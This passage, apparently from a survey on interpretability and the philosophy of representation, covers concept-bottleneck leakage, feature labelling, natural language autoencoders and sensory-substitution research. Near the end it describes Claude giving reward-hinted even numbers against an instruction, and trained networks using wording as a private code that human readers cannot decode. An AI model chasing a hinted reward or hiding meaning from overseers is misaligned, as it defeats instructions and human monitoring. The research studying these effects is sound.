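On faces, the foundation models' labels more than doubled the leakage, but a developer who checked only the answers would have no reason to prefer the human labels. On birds, the model with human labels leaked most. Low leakage is not always a good sign, because the score ignores cases in which the units carry less information than the true concepts. Another bird model in the study had a leakage score of 0.01 but scored only 0.25 for concepts and 0.27 for answers.

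### Correcting a concept by hand

One attraction of a bottleneck is that a person can correct it by replacing a unit's output with the value she believes to be true. The readout then computes a new answer. Researchers call this an intervention. When Koh and colleagues simulated interventions on the x-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. But in a joint model with λ at 0.01, replacing all ten concepts with their true values slightly increased the error.

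In the donkey network, the engineer looks at a photograph of a donkey, sees that hooves are present and changes the unit's output from 0.7 to 1. The readout then classifies the donkey as a horse, because her correction erased the only information it had about the animal. If she does this for every photograph, accuracy drops from 100 to 50 per cent, even though every value she enters is true.

A leaky unit has no single value that means only "present". Koh and colleagues faced a version of this problem with the birds, because the readouts of their joint and sequential models used unbounded scores rather than probabilities. To mark an attribute as present, they set its score to the 95th percentile of its values in training. In the donkey network, the same rule would set the value to 0.9, and the network would classify every donkey as a horse.

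Parisini and colleagues describe a medical case in which extra information in a named feature would be dangerous. A model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but spread is not one of the concepts, so training may cause the tumour-grade unit to encode signs of it too. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the information about spread that the readout receives.

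### Remedies

Rounding each output to 0 or 1 removes the difference between 0.7 and 0.9. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) notes that this prevents leakage but makes predictions less accurate. Mahinpei and colleagues found that leakage can persist after rounding, because the yes-or-no answers of many meaningless concepts can together describe a picture in some detail. Parisini and colleagues measured almost no leakage in models that combined rounding with independent training. These results are compatible, because independent training uses only true concept values to train the readout, which therefore can't learn what a unit's errors reveal.

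Rounding also discards the unit's uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues tried to preserve that uncertainty by running the network many times with random units switched off, rounding each result, and averaging the rounded results. On the four clusters, accuracy stayed at chance. On data where points of one class were hard to assign to either side of the line, accuracy rose from 51.9 to 95.2 per cent. Lockhart and colleagues consider this a legitimate use of uncertainty. By Kalampalikis and colleagues' measure it would count as leakage, because the true concepts alone are not enough to reach that accuracy. Whether this information goes beyond the unit's name depends on whether the unit is meant to represent uncertainty about the concept as well as the concept itself.

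*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds a training requirement that each unit's output be predictable from its own concept. Since horses and donkeys both have hooves, the best prediction for the donkey network is 0.8 every time, and training would penalise both 0.7 and 0.9 for differing from it. Kalampalikis and colleagues instead let the designer specify which concepts may affect which answers. This blocks irrelevant concepts, but if "hooves" may affect "horse", the difference between 0.7 and 0.9 can still influence the answer.

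### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that leakage, which all these remedies treat as bad, is often necessary because lists of concepts are usually incomplete. Without leakage, a model can't reliably identify reptiles if its list omits "scales". He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Sufficiency requires the rest of the representation to keep everything the picture reveals about the answer beyond the named concepts. Localisation requires the part that a person edits to contribute exactly what the true concept would.

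To encourage this, he added a training term that measures the error in the model's answer when all the named concepts are set to their true values. He tested a leaky model with only 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed units on identifying birds. It identified 73.3 per cent correctly, compared with 47.6 per cent for an independently trained model without the unnamed units. The two models recognised the concepts about equally well, and correcting concepts improved the leaky model's answers. He also compared the five inputs that each model's readout weighted most heavily for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, nearly as many as two independent models that differed only in their random starting weights. Without the added training term, the overlap was 2.0.

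This is good evidence that a model can carry extra information and still use its named concepts. However, most of the extra information in this model probably travels through unnamed units, so the result is only weak evidence about a "hooves" unit that also identifies donkeys. Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that when the list of concepts is incomplete, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions, which seems too strong. A readout that receives only rounded, independently trained concepts may often be wrong, but a person can trace each of its answers to those concepts.

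An improvement in a model's answers after a concept is corrected is weaker evidence than it seems that the concept carries only its named meaning. Some models represent each concept with two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction selects between them. Parisini and colleagues found that on two of five datasets, the vector matching the concept's true value carried more information about the answer than the other. Choosing the true value can therefore improve the answer partly because training stored extra information in that vector.

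In another reply, *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (October 2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, prove that correcting concepts to their true values can do unlimited damage even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as nearly as one likes. The readout may have learned to combine the predicted concepts, including their errors, with the extra information. Correcting only the concepts then gives it a combination it has not learned to handle.

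A busy person will correct only a few concepts. In a test on birds with 50 concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga's training term made correcting all of them slightly helpful on average. But when the concepts were corrected in random orders, the error rose above its starting level at some stage in 91.2 per cent of those orders. Adding a penalty for corrections that raise the error reduced this to 51.4 per cent, while accuracy stayed at about 78 per cent. These percentages overstate the problem because they count any increase, however small. The penalty also cut the average worst increase by 92.6 per cent, so most of the remaining harm was slight.

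### One meaning, two meanings or a different one

A leaky "hooves" unit might have lost its intended meaning, gained a second one, or kept its original meaning while also carrying other information. To test for a lost meaning, the engineer could use pictures of horses whose hooves are hidden by long grass, labelled "no hooves visible", and pictures of cows on a road with their hooves in view. If the unit stays at 0.9 for the horses and falls to 0.1 for the cows, it doesn't stand for visible hooves.

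Parisini and colleagues trained a model on a task where the answer was "yes" if either of two concepts was present. With λ at 0.01, the outputs of the first concept's unit were distributed more like the answer than like the concept. This mismatch was probably there from the start, not the result of a change in meaning, since joint training started from scratch. To observe a change, a researcher could train a clean unit on concept labels alone and then continue with joint training.

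If the "hooves" unit passes the test with cows and long grass, the engineer can apply Harding's test for use to the information the unit carries beyond its name. For every horse and donkey, she replaces the unit's output with 0.8, its average when hooves are present, and checks whether the network's answers get worse.

Whether extra information in a model counts as a second meaning or a side channel depends partly on whether a person can change one piece of information without changing the other. In Espinosa Zarlenga's model with 500 unnamed units, a person can correct a named concept and leave those units alone, so "side channel" describes them accurately. The "hooves" unit uses a single number to represent both whether hooves are present and which animal it is. An output of 0.9 for a donkey would be right about the hooves and wrong about the animal, which is a reason to say that the unit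 has two meanings.

The hoof unit's training history also matters, at least on accounts that tie meaning to selection. Joint training penalised the unit when its output failed to separate horses from donkeys, so separating them became one of its functions. In sequential training, only the hoof labels shaped the unit. The difference between its outputs for horses and donkeys was a by-product that the readout later learned to use. On an account based on present use, the two units would be alike, because the readout uses outputs of 0.7 and 0.9 in the same way in both cases.

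Espinosa Zarlenga also showed that training a readout can give units a meaning that the training does not directly reward. He chose 22 units in an ordinary bird classifier and repeatedly overwrote their outputs with the true values of 22 concepts during training, penalising the classifier only for predicting the wrong species. The units' own outputs still became predictive of the concepts, with an average score of 0.81, where guessing scores 0.5. Correcting those outputs improved the classifier's answers.

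## Labels given after training and how they are tested and revised

Most networks have no named units, so researchers have to label features after training. They can look at what activates a feature, or change its activity and see what happens to the output. Either way, later evidence may count against the label.

### Labelling a feature from its inputs

The usual routine has four steps:

1. Run the network on a large collection of texts or pictures and record the feature's activity for each.
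2. Pick out the examples with the highest activity.
3. Ask a person or a language model to describe what they have in common.
4. Give a language model only this description, and ask it to predict the feature's activity on new examples.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) applies this routine to a language model that limits how many units can be active at once. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, described the texts that most strongly activated a unit, then used its description to sort 20 new texts, half of which activated the unit. Its accuracy averaged 87 per cent over 100 units. For the units of a small ordinary model, accuracy was 57 per cent, not much better than guessing.

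Scores are fairly stable when averaged over 100 units, but not for a single unit. If a label is right 87 per cent of the time, its score on 20 texts will typically be off by about eight points by chance, so two equally good labels can easily score ten points apart.

A label that fits the texts that activate a feature most strongly may also fail to describe most of the feature's range of activity. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports significantly lower scores when the test texts are all chosen at random than when they include some that strongly activate the feature.

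Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked labels that GPT-4 had written for units of an older language model, GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 labels from the 0.6 per cent that GPT-4 had scored highest, and wrote new sentences containing things each label covered. The units were active for only 64 per cent of these. One unit labelled "days of the week" was active for a Wednesday but not for a Thursday. The labels also covered only half of the inputs that activated the units.

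These labels had scored highly because the original test used just ten texts, five with very high activity and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a unit that responds only to "2000" but is labelled "2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts contains it is about 0.5 per cent, so the test will almost never expose the mistake. A better test deliberately includes examples that the label covers but the first collection lacked.

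### One unit on three datasets

A label can be wrong because of the collection of texts used to choose it. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studied BERT, a language model that turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers. The paper compared the sentences from different collections that most strongly activated unit 221 of the same network. Among questions from the website Quora, these sentences were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they began with dates, as in "On 15 September 1940". In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and bags.

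Bolukbasi and colleagues had pairs of annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in the top sentences for 20 of 25 units and 27 of 33 random directions, but in only 4 of 29 random sets of sentences. Across four datasets, each unit showed 2.5 different patterns on average.

The random directions suggest an explanation. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each dataset fills its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction, even a meaningless one, are therefore likely to be close together and alike. A pattern among ten top sentences may reflect only how close they are in that space.

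Some directions represent a concept across a wider range of inputs. Among the Quora questions, the word "quick" became steadily rarer as unit 275 became more active. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish global concepts, which become more common along a direction from any starting point, from dataset-level concepts, which do so only within one dataset's region. Someone who labels unit 221 from Quora alone can't tell which kind she has found, so her label's failure on the Wikipedia sentences isn't evidence that the unit's meaning has changed.

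### What a good score leaves open

Even an accurate label may describe something the network never learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models of various sizes and on copies of them with random weights. For the larger models, labels for the autoencoders' features scored about as well on the random copies as on the originals. When the researchers kept the trained weights but replaced the input with random noise, so that a word no longer had a consistent representation, the scores dropped to near chance.

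A network with random weights still passes on information about which word it has received. A direction that responds only to the word "horse" is easy to label, and the label will predict its activity well. Features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while those in the random copies stayed tied to one word or a few. The labels on the random copies could therefore be true, and on the information account those directions may even have the meanings given in their labels. But the random copies were never trained, so training could not have given their directions the function of indicating anything.

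Some scores also change little when the autoencoder is randomised instead of the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), random baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for causal editing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for trained autoencoders. But *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes scores based on human annotations of pictures, and one of the scores fell to nearly zero for an untrained autoencoder.

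Scores also vary with details of the test unrelated to the feature. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 features in each of two language models, changing one part of the routine at a time. Rewording the labels made little difference to most measures. But when they drew a new random sample of texts from the same collection, stable differences between features accounted for at most 18 per cent of the variation in detection scores, which come from sorting texts as in step 4. The average over all features barely changed, so a researcher who looked only at averages would miss the problem.

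A drop in score on a new collection of text is harder to interpret, because a feature may really be specific to one kind of text. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore compared two collections of general web text. On one measure, the ten best-scoring features in each collection overlapped less than chance would predict. Because both collections were general web text, specialisation is unlikely to explain this, and sampling noise is the likelier cause.

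### Labelling a feature from its effects

The second way to label a feature is to change its activity and record how the output changes. The researcher raises or lowers the activity, or replaces it with the value the feature has for another input. Huang and colleagues used prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the activity of selected units with the activity those units had when the year was 2000. If the units carry the year to the later layers, the model should now answer 2001.

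On most tasks, units chosen using GPT-4's labels had about as much effect as units chosen at random. Units chosen because their activity closely followed the concept had far more effect, so the network did contain units that mattered for these tasks, but using the labels did not identify them. Joshi and colleagues point out more generally that a label's success at predicting activity is evidence of an association and does not confirm that the feature plays any causal role.

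A feature's first label can also be based on its effects on the model's output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) did this in two ways in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. One was to multiply the feature's direction by the model's final weights to see which tokens (words or parts of words) the feature makes more likely. The other was to amplify the feature and see which tokens' scores rose most. A language model then turned the list of tokens into a label.

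To test whether a label correctly described a feature's effects, researchers amplified the feature while the model wrote, did the same with two random features, and asked a judge to pick the text that matched the label. Labels written from outputs generally did better on this test, while labels written from inputs were better at predicting what activates a feature. The gaps were often large, reaching 15 to 30 percentage points. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence usually did best on both measures.

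The two routes can disagree without either being mistaken. One feature was active mainly for sentences about business and competition, and amplifying it made the model write about war. Together, these facts describe a feature that promotes "war" in business contexts, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two labels for 100 features, using only labels that had passed both tests:

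| Relation between the two labels | Share of features |
|---|---|
| They say much the same | 41% |
| They describe different sides of the feature and fit together | 23% |
| The output label is a more general version of the input label | 23% |
| They have no clear connection | 13% |

For more than half of these features, then, a researcher who used only one route would have reason to revise her label after trying the other. Which label gives the feature's meaning depends on the theory of content. An information account favours the label based on the business sentences, while a use account favours the one about war.

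Looking at outputs also showed that some features researchers had called dead can be activated. Researchers call a feature dead if nothing in their collection activates it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such features and wrote prompts based on the tokens each one promoted or suppressed. These prompts activated 62 per cent of the features in the main stream of activity that passes between layers, but only 9 per cent of those inside the layers. Most of the revived features responded to a prompt with a single ordinary token in it, which shows that they can be active but is little evidence of what they do in normal text.

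Evidence from a feature's effects also has limits. The lists contain only tokens in the model's vocabulary, so they poorly describe a feature that tracks, say, position in a sentence. Amplifying a feature may also push its activity to levels that never occur naturally, and the resulting text may have little to do with the feature's ordinary role.

### When a label works on one dataset and fails on another

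Suppose a researcher studies an image network that sorts photographs into categories, including horses, zebras, awnings and bushes. She labels one feature "horse" after looking at pictures from a riding school. To test the label, she takes 100 new riding-school pictures that activate the feature and 100 that do not. Horses appear in 96 of the first group and 3 of the second, so the label correctly predicts whether the feature is active for 193 of the 200 pictures (96 + 97), or 96.5 per cent.

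She repeats the test with pictures from a safari park. Only 22 of the 100 pictures that activate the feature show horses, as do 2 of the 100 that don't activate it. The label is right for 22 + 98 = 120 pictures, or 60 per cent. With 200 pictures, chance typically moves such a score by only three or four points, so the drop is real. Of the 78 pictures that activate the feature but don't show a horse, 70 show the same kind of thing.

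What to do next depends on what that thing is and how the network uses the activity. She sets the feature to zero for those 70 pictures and counts how many the network puts in the right category before and after. Here are three results she might get:

| What the 70 pictures show | Right answers before | Right answers with the feature at zero | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebras in clear view | 66 | 31 | The label is too narrow |
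| Awnings over souvenir stalls | 65 | 38 | The feature has a second meaning |
| Dark bushes at dusk | 9 | 57 | The feature errs |

When the feature is active on the bushes, it leads the network to answer "horse", and removing that activity mostly corrects the answer. If the feature is inactive on the same bushes at noon, that is further evidence that its response to them is an error. The label "horse" should then stay, even though it scores 60 per cent. "Horse or dark bush" would score 95 per cent and be more useful for predicting the feature's activity, but using it would mean including the feature's mistakes in its meaning.

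The feature's activity on zebras and awnings helps the network, so it would be odd to call it an error. To tell these two cases apart, she looks for one description that covers both the old and the new pictures, and tests it on things she hasn't tried. If "animal of the horse family" is right, donkeys should also activate the feature. If 46 of 50 new donkey pictures do, she should replace "horse" with the broader label. For horses and awnings, she might try "things held up on thin legs". If only 1 of 50 pictures of tables activates the feature, that description fails, and two separate labels fit better.

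If the number of right answers hardly changes, the network may not be using the activity for those pictures, and the result supports none of the three diagnoses. She should also set other features to zero, to check whether any disturbance of that size has the same effect. The diagnosis of error relies on the network's task as the standard of correctness, as Harding's does.

### Feature splitting

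The zebra case depends on there being a single feature to label. An autoencoder with a longer list of directions might have found separate ones for horses, zebras and donkeys, and one with a still longer list might have found separate ones for grazing horses and horses with riders. Researchers call this feature splitting. Williams and colleagues note that how many features are found, and how specific they are, depends on the experimenter's choices, and that researchers have no principled way to choose between the results.

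Many researchers treat this as a sign that they have not yet found the network's true features. Williams and colleagues question whether a single correct set exists. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which of them an animal is really made of. Likewise, a researcher might use a coarse set of features to control a network's output and a finer one to detect deception. On this view, a set of features is good if it helps researchers explain, predict and intervene for the purpose at hand.

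That reply is convincing when a coarse feature splits into finer ones, since "horse" and "grazing horse" can both be accurate. It is less convincing when two sets of features are equally fine and still differ. Van der Ben and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders trained on identical data learned different features because they started from different random numbers, which a difference of purpose can't explain.

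Joshi and colleagues ask what the available evidence can settle. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no method can tell a sentiment feature from a topic feature using those data alone. Texts in which one changes without the other would make the distinction testable. They argue that features can be readable without being unique, and that evidence usually leaves several candidates. This view is compatible with much of what Williams and colleagues say, but it demands more of researchers, who have to state which alternatives their evidence rules out.

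A label can be right or wrong about a particular direction whether or not that direction belongs to a privileged set. But it is risky to conclude from one autoencoder's list of features that the network has no zebra feature.

### Turning activity into text and back

Natural language autoencoders describe a language model's internal activity in text, without using a list of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two modified copies of a language model to do this. The first receives a layer's whole activity at one token and writes a few short passages about it. The second tries to reconstruct the activity from those passages alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original.

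The text can earn that reward without being true or even readable. Early versions wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of the text the model had been reading. After full training on three Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activity.

The explanations have led to discoveries that other evidence confirmed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations repeatedly mentioned Russian long before the answer began, so researchers looked for faulty training data. They found prompts that had been translated into English paired with replies left in the original language.

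The explanations also contain many false details. One explanation of a passage about Korean historical records included the name of a chronicle that was not in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details, and that claims recurring at several tokens were more reliable. They advise reading the explanations for themes.

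Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the versions Anthropic released for four open models. Between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims in the explanations were unsupported or contradicted by the text the model had read. Yet a judge who saw only the explanation could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. For example, one text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gave three wrong names but correctly conveyed that the sentence was about somebody's real name.

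An unsupported claim may still describe the activity correctly, since a model may represent something it has inferred or expects to come next. But this can't justify the three names. Lek and colleagues also trained their own versions and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

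Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested why false details survive training by changing one specific claim at a time in the explanations for one of the released models and measuring whether the reconstruction got worse. It clearly did for only about 2 per cent of 1,517 claims. The test is insensitive, so the true share is probably higher, but most details seem to contribute little to the reconstruction. The activity often did not contain these details, and the gist of the explanation was enough for a good reconstruction.

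In small artificial tasks, Dingeto found that the two networks came to rely on false statements, using the wording as a private code with a meaning no English reader would find in it. A second reconstructor, trained separately, could make little use of those statements but still used the true ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw little sign of such a code in the Claude models, where paraphrasing an explanation or translating it into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

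Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successful reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to identify the activity, not that it describes what the activity does. Interventions help, but their results can also be interpreted in more than one way. In one experiment, a prompt asked Claude for an odd number while hinting that even numbers would earn a reward, and Claude usually gave an even one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, turned both versions back into activity and added the difference to the model. Claude then gave odd numbers more often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation had captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the change would have the same effect on a representation of the instructions,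 or on a mere tendency towards certain answers.

Labels for single concepts, such as "horse", don't show how active concepts are combined. Chalmers points out that if "kill" and "humans" are both active, a system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". An autoencoder that writes sentences will produce one or the other, but it may produce the wrong one, because the themes of these explanations are more trustworthy than their details and the two sentences have the same theme.

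## Sensory substitution and brain areas that receive a new sense

A test of whether a carrier can take on a new meaning would keep the carrier and connect it to something new, much as the riding school did when it moved its camera to a field of donkeys. Since the 1960s, researchers have made far larger changes of this kind to the senses of people and animals. Human subjects can also report what the new input feels like.

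### Cameras connected to the skin, the tongue and the ear

In 1969, the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues described a device that turned camera images into touch. It was the first well-known case of sensory substitution, in which one sense supplies information usually gained through another. In *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness* (2003), the philosophers Hurley and Noë describe versions in which a camera worn on a blind person's head or shoulder drives vibrators or electrodes on the back or thigh. At first, users felt only a pattern on the skin. After adapting, which sometimes took only a few minutes, they reported perceiving objects at a distance, some partly hiding others.

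The best-known report comes from a user, Guarniero, who wrote that "the sensations no longer felt as if they were on my back". Guarniero came to perceive objects as having a top and bottom and a left and right, but no depth. In *Reading the World through the Skin and Ears*, Deroy and Auvray (2012) point out that Guarniero was a philosophy student and that philosophers have relied heavily on this one statement.

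Later devices use other parts of the body. *Neural Networks Mediating Perceptual Learning in Congenital Blindness* describes one for the tongue, in which a webcam mounted on goggles controls 100 electrodes in a grid two centimetres wide. The vOICe, a device for the ear, scans each image from left to right and turns it into sound. Higher points produce higher pitches, and brighter points produce louder sounds.

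According to Deroy and Auvray, most users of the touch devices can walk around and avoid obstacles within an hour or two. They also begin to locate objects and describe their shapes, and they can tell that an object is approaching because its pattern grows. Users need about eight hours of practice to become reasonably proficient with the tongue device. Trained users of the sound devices can point at objects and sort them into categories.

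Bach-y-Rita stressed that users had to control the camera themselves. If it stayed still or someone else moved it, they still felt only a pattern on the skin. Control may matter because a user who turns left and feels the pattern slide right can learn that its source is out in the room. She has much less evidence of this when the pattern slides without her moving.

The device changed what the skin's activity was connected to without changing the skin itself. Vibration at one spot on the back had indicated only that something was touching her there. Once the camera was running, it also indicated that something stood in a particular direction. On an information account, the meaning changed as soon as the device was on, whereas on a use account it changed only when she began to steer around objects. Shea's theory also requires some practice, because it relies on outcomes that learning has stabilised.

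On any of these accounts, the old meaning probably survived. Hurley and Noë think an adapted user could still feel the vibration on her back if she paid attention to it. The skin's activity would then have gained a second meaning, as the "hooves" unit did when it began to distinguish horses from donkeys. But the skin is only the first stage, and practice may well have changed the patterns further inside the brain.

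### Seeing or reading

Deroy and Auvray think that using a sensory substitution device is closer to reading than to "seeing with the skin", as early reports claimed. Someone learning to read already understands spoken words and learns to recognise the same words by sight. With practice this becomes automatic, though she still sees the letters rather than hearing them. In their view, a user of the vOICe likewise learns a code for objects and shapes she already knows, and she recognises a right angle partly because she already knows what one is.

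Deroy and Auvray base their case largely on what users can't do. Using a device remains slower and takes more effort than ordinary sight, touch or hearing, and nobody has shown that users can track several objects at once. Training also transfers better to new objects from familiar categories than from unfamiliar ones, which suggests that users rely on what they know about kinds of things. Deroy and Auvray add that shapes perceived through a device lack the pleasures and pains that usually go with them. This is weaker evidence, because people who gain sight after a cataract operation report the same lack at first, and nobody doubts that they see.

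Hurley and Noë's account offers a reply to the reading view. With the camera, as with the eyes, an object grows as the user walks towards it, moves to the right as the user turns left and disappears behind whatever is in front of it. Touch and the words on a page do not follow these rules. The reading view also has trouble explaining why users must move the camera themselves, since anyone can read a newspaper that someone else holds. Deroy and Auvray question how necessary such feedback is for learning, and they think their comparison best fits devices like the vOICe, whose code is largely a convention.

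Users' descriptions don't settle what kind of experience the device produces. When blindfolded sighted people tried the vOICe, many found the experience more visual when locating objects and more auditory when identifying them. Some compared it to a new sense, like sonar. Deroy and Auvray warn that asking people what the experience is like may prompt them to guess what the experimenter hopes to hear.

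Both sides can agree that a pattern of touch or sound comes to stand for something in front of the camera, but they disagree about how. If the skill is like reading, the pattern gets its new meaning by calling up representations the user already has, and their meanings stay the same. Similarly, learning to read the word "horse" does not change what the reader means by "horse".

The codes aren't wholly arbitrary either, because people link some sounds and sights without training. Deroy and Auvray describe an experiment in which two-and-a-half-year-olds tended to match made-up words like "bamu" to rounded shapes and words like "kuh-tee" to angular ones. From an early age, most people also associate higher pitches with smaller or brighter things. Touch devices benefit from a closer match, because a square on the skin has the same shape as a square in view.

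These links may help or hinder a designer. The vOICe uses loudness for brightness and pitch for height, so a listener who takes a high note to mean something small or bright will misinterpret it. Because the sounds already had associations when the designer chose them, some intended meanings will be easier to teach than others.

### Dominance and deference

When a camera sends signals through the skin, they travel along the usual nerves to the usual part of the brain. Hurley and Noë also consider cases in which signals from one source reach an area of cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, that normally serves another. The result is cortical dominance if activity in that area still feels as it did before, and cortical deference if the experience changes to match the new source.

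| Case | Area of cortex | New source of input | What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amputee with a phantom arm | Touch area for the arm | Touch on the face | The person feels the face and the missing arm being stroked | Dominance |
| Synaesthesia with coloured hearing | Colour area of visual cortex | Spoken words | The person sees colours | Dominance |
| Ferrets with redirected nerves | Auditory cortex | Light | The animal responds as it does to light | Deference |
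| People blind from early life who read Braille | Visual cortex | Touch | Disrupting the area makes dots seem to vanish or appear | Deference |

The verdict on synaesthesia is tentative, because it assumes that signals from speech reach the colour area through unusual connections.

The distinction concerns what an experience is like, which is not quite the same as what a brain state stands for. When someone strokes the amputee's face, he feels a touch on his missing arm, so the activity in his arm area seems to be wrong in both respects. But a brain state could feel visual and still correctly indicate a line drawn on the palm.

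Hurley and Noë reject two simple explanations of why some brain areas defer to new input and others don't. The first is that areas defer to input from a different sense but not to input from elsewhere in the same sense. Synaesthesia doesn't fit this, because the area receives input from a different sense and still doesn't defer. The second is that areas defer only if the change comes early in life. But synaesthesia also begins early, so an early change isn't enough for deference, and even if it were necessary, we would still need to explain why.

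Hurley and Noë's own explanation extends their account of the camera. In each sense, stimulation changes in a characteristic way as the perceiver moves. Blinking, for example, interrupts sight but not hearing. On this view, an experience is visual because the perceiver has a practical grasp of the visual pattern of changes. An area defers when its new input becomes part of such a pattern. Hurley and Noë therefore expect dominance when the person is passive, or when the area's activity is left "dangling", unconnected to anything the person does. They predict that an amputee who strokes his own face while watching in a mirror will stop feeling the touch on his missing arm. Synaesthesia is harder for them to explain, because people who see coloured letters still see the colours after years of active reading.

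Goggles that swap left and right offer a test that doesn't require rerouting nerves. In a 1962 study by James Taylor, a wearer who practised cycling came to see buildings on the correct side, although the writing on their signs still looked reversed. Practice at reading corrected the writing too. Hurley and Noë count this as deference within vision. Harris argued instead that vision stays reversed and the felt position of the hand changes to match it. Either change would restore the agreement between eye and hand, so an observer who sees only that the wearer now reaches in the right direction can't tell whether the visual signal or the felt position of the hand has changed its meaning.

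### Ferrets with visual input to auditory cortex

In rerouting experiments on newborn ferrets, surgeons redirected nerve fibres from the eye to the auditory thalamus, which normally relays signals from the ears to auditory cortex. When the animals were adults, cells in their auditory cortex responded to lines at particular angles, and cells that responded to similar angles were clustered in patches, as they are in visual cortex.

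A follow-up study tested how the ferrets responded to this activity. The researchers rewired only one side of the brain and used the normal side to train the animals to respond in one way to a light and in another to a sound. When they presented lights that only the rewired side could detect, the ferrets gave the response they had learned for light. Damage to the remaining visual pathway had no significant effect, but destroying the rewired auditory cortex abolished the response.

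The philosopher Ned Block suggested to Hurley and Noë that the area might have a new function without producing a new kind of experience. This possibility matters less for meaning, since most theories of content rely on information, use or function. Light caused the area's activity and the animal used that activity to respond to light, so the activity much more plausibly means "light" than "sound".

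It is less clear that the same carrier had a different meaning before the rewiring. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, report that connections within the rewired auditory cortex came to resemble those of visual cortex and differed markedly from the normal auditory pattern. The surgeons also operated on the first day of life, before the area had taken on its usual function. The ferrets therefore resemble a network trained from the start on different data, and don't show an established sound feature becoming a light feature. Hurley and Noë themselves accept that rerouting can change the properties of single cells.

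The rewired area kept much the same connections with other auditory areas and formed no unusual ones with visual cortex. Since the ferrets still gave the response for light, some later stage must have distinguished this activity from the activity that sounds produce. Makin and Krakauer note that the animals only had to detect a light, so the experiment doesn't show that they used the map of angles. In their view, auditory cortex may simply have applied a general operation, detecting a signal, to a new input.

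### Stimulating the visual cortex of blind people

Much of the human evidence comes from transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head induces brief electric currents in the cortex beneath it. A single pulse can cause a sensation, and repeated pulses can disrupt what the area is doing. In a 1997 study by Cohen and colleagues, pulses over the visual cortex of people blind from early life doubled their errors in reading Braille, compared with pulses into the air. Some participants reported missing dots, extra dots or dots that made no sense. In later work, similar pulses did not affect Braille reading in people who had lost their sight at about age 14 or later.

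These errors show that the stimulation interfered with reading, but not necessarily with touch. Amedi, Floel and colleagues (2004), in *Transcranial magnetic stimulation of the occipital pole interferes with verbal processing*, found that pulses at the back of the head also disrupt how blind people process words. Kupers, Pappens and Maertens de Noordhout (2007), in *rTMS of the occipital cortex abolishes Braille reading and repetition priming*, report significantly more errors after stimulating visual cortex, but not after stimulating the main touch area. Makin and Krakauer treat a similar pattern in the 1997 results as a warning sign, because reading with the fingers should depend on the touch area at least as much as on visual cortex. The reports of extra dots suggest that touch was disturbed, but someone who misread a letter might also report extra dots.

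An experiment with the tongue device avoids this problem because nobody had to read. Kupers, Fumal and colleagues (2006), in *Transcranial magnetic stimulation of the visual cortex induces somatotopically organized qualia*, stimulated the visual cortex of blind and sighted people before and after they trained with the device. Before training, nobody reported a feeling of touch. Afterwards, three of eight people blind from early life and one of five who had become blind later felt something on the tongue. Sighted people who trained blindfolded and did the task equally well felt nothing on the tongue. Kupers and colleagues conclude that the experience reflects the visual cortex's new source of input, as deference predicts.

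*TMS of the occipital cortex induces tactile sensations in the fingers* (2008) reports a similar result for Braille. Magnetic pulses to the visual cortex caused some early-blind readers to feel sensations in their fingers, while sighted people only saw flashes. Readers who spent more hours a day on Braille tended to have more places on the visual cortex that produced these sensations.

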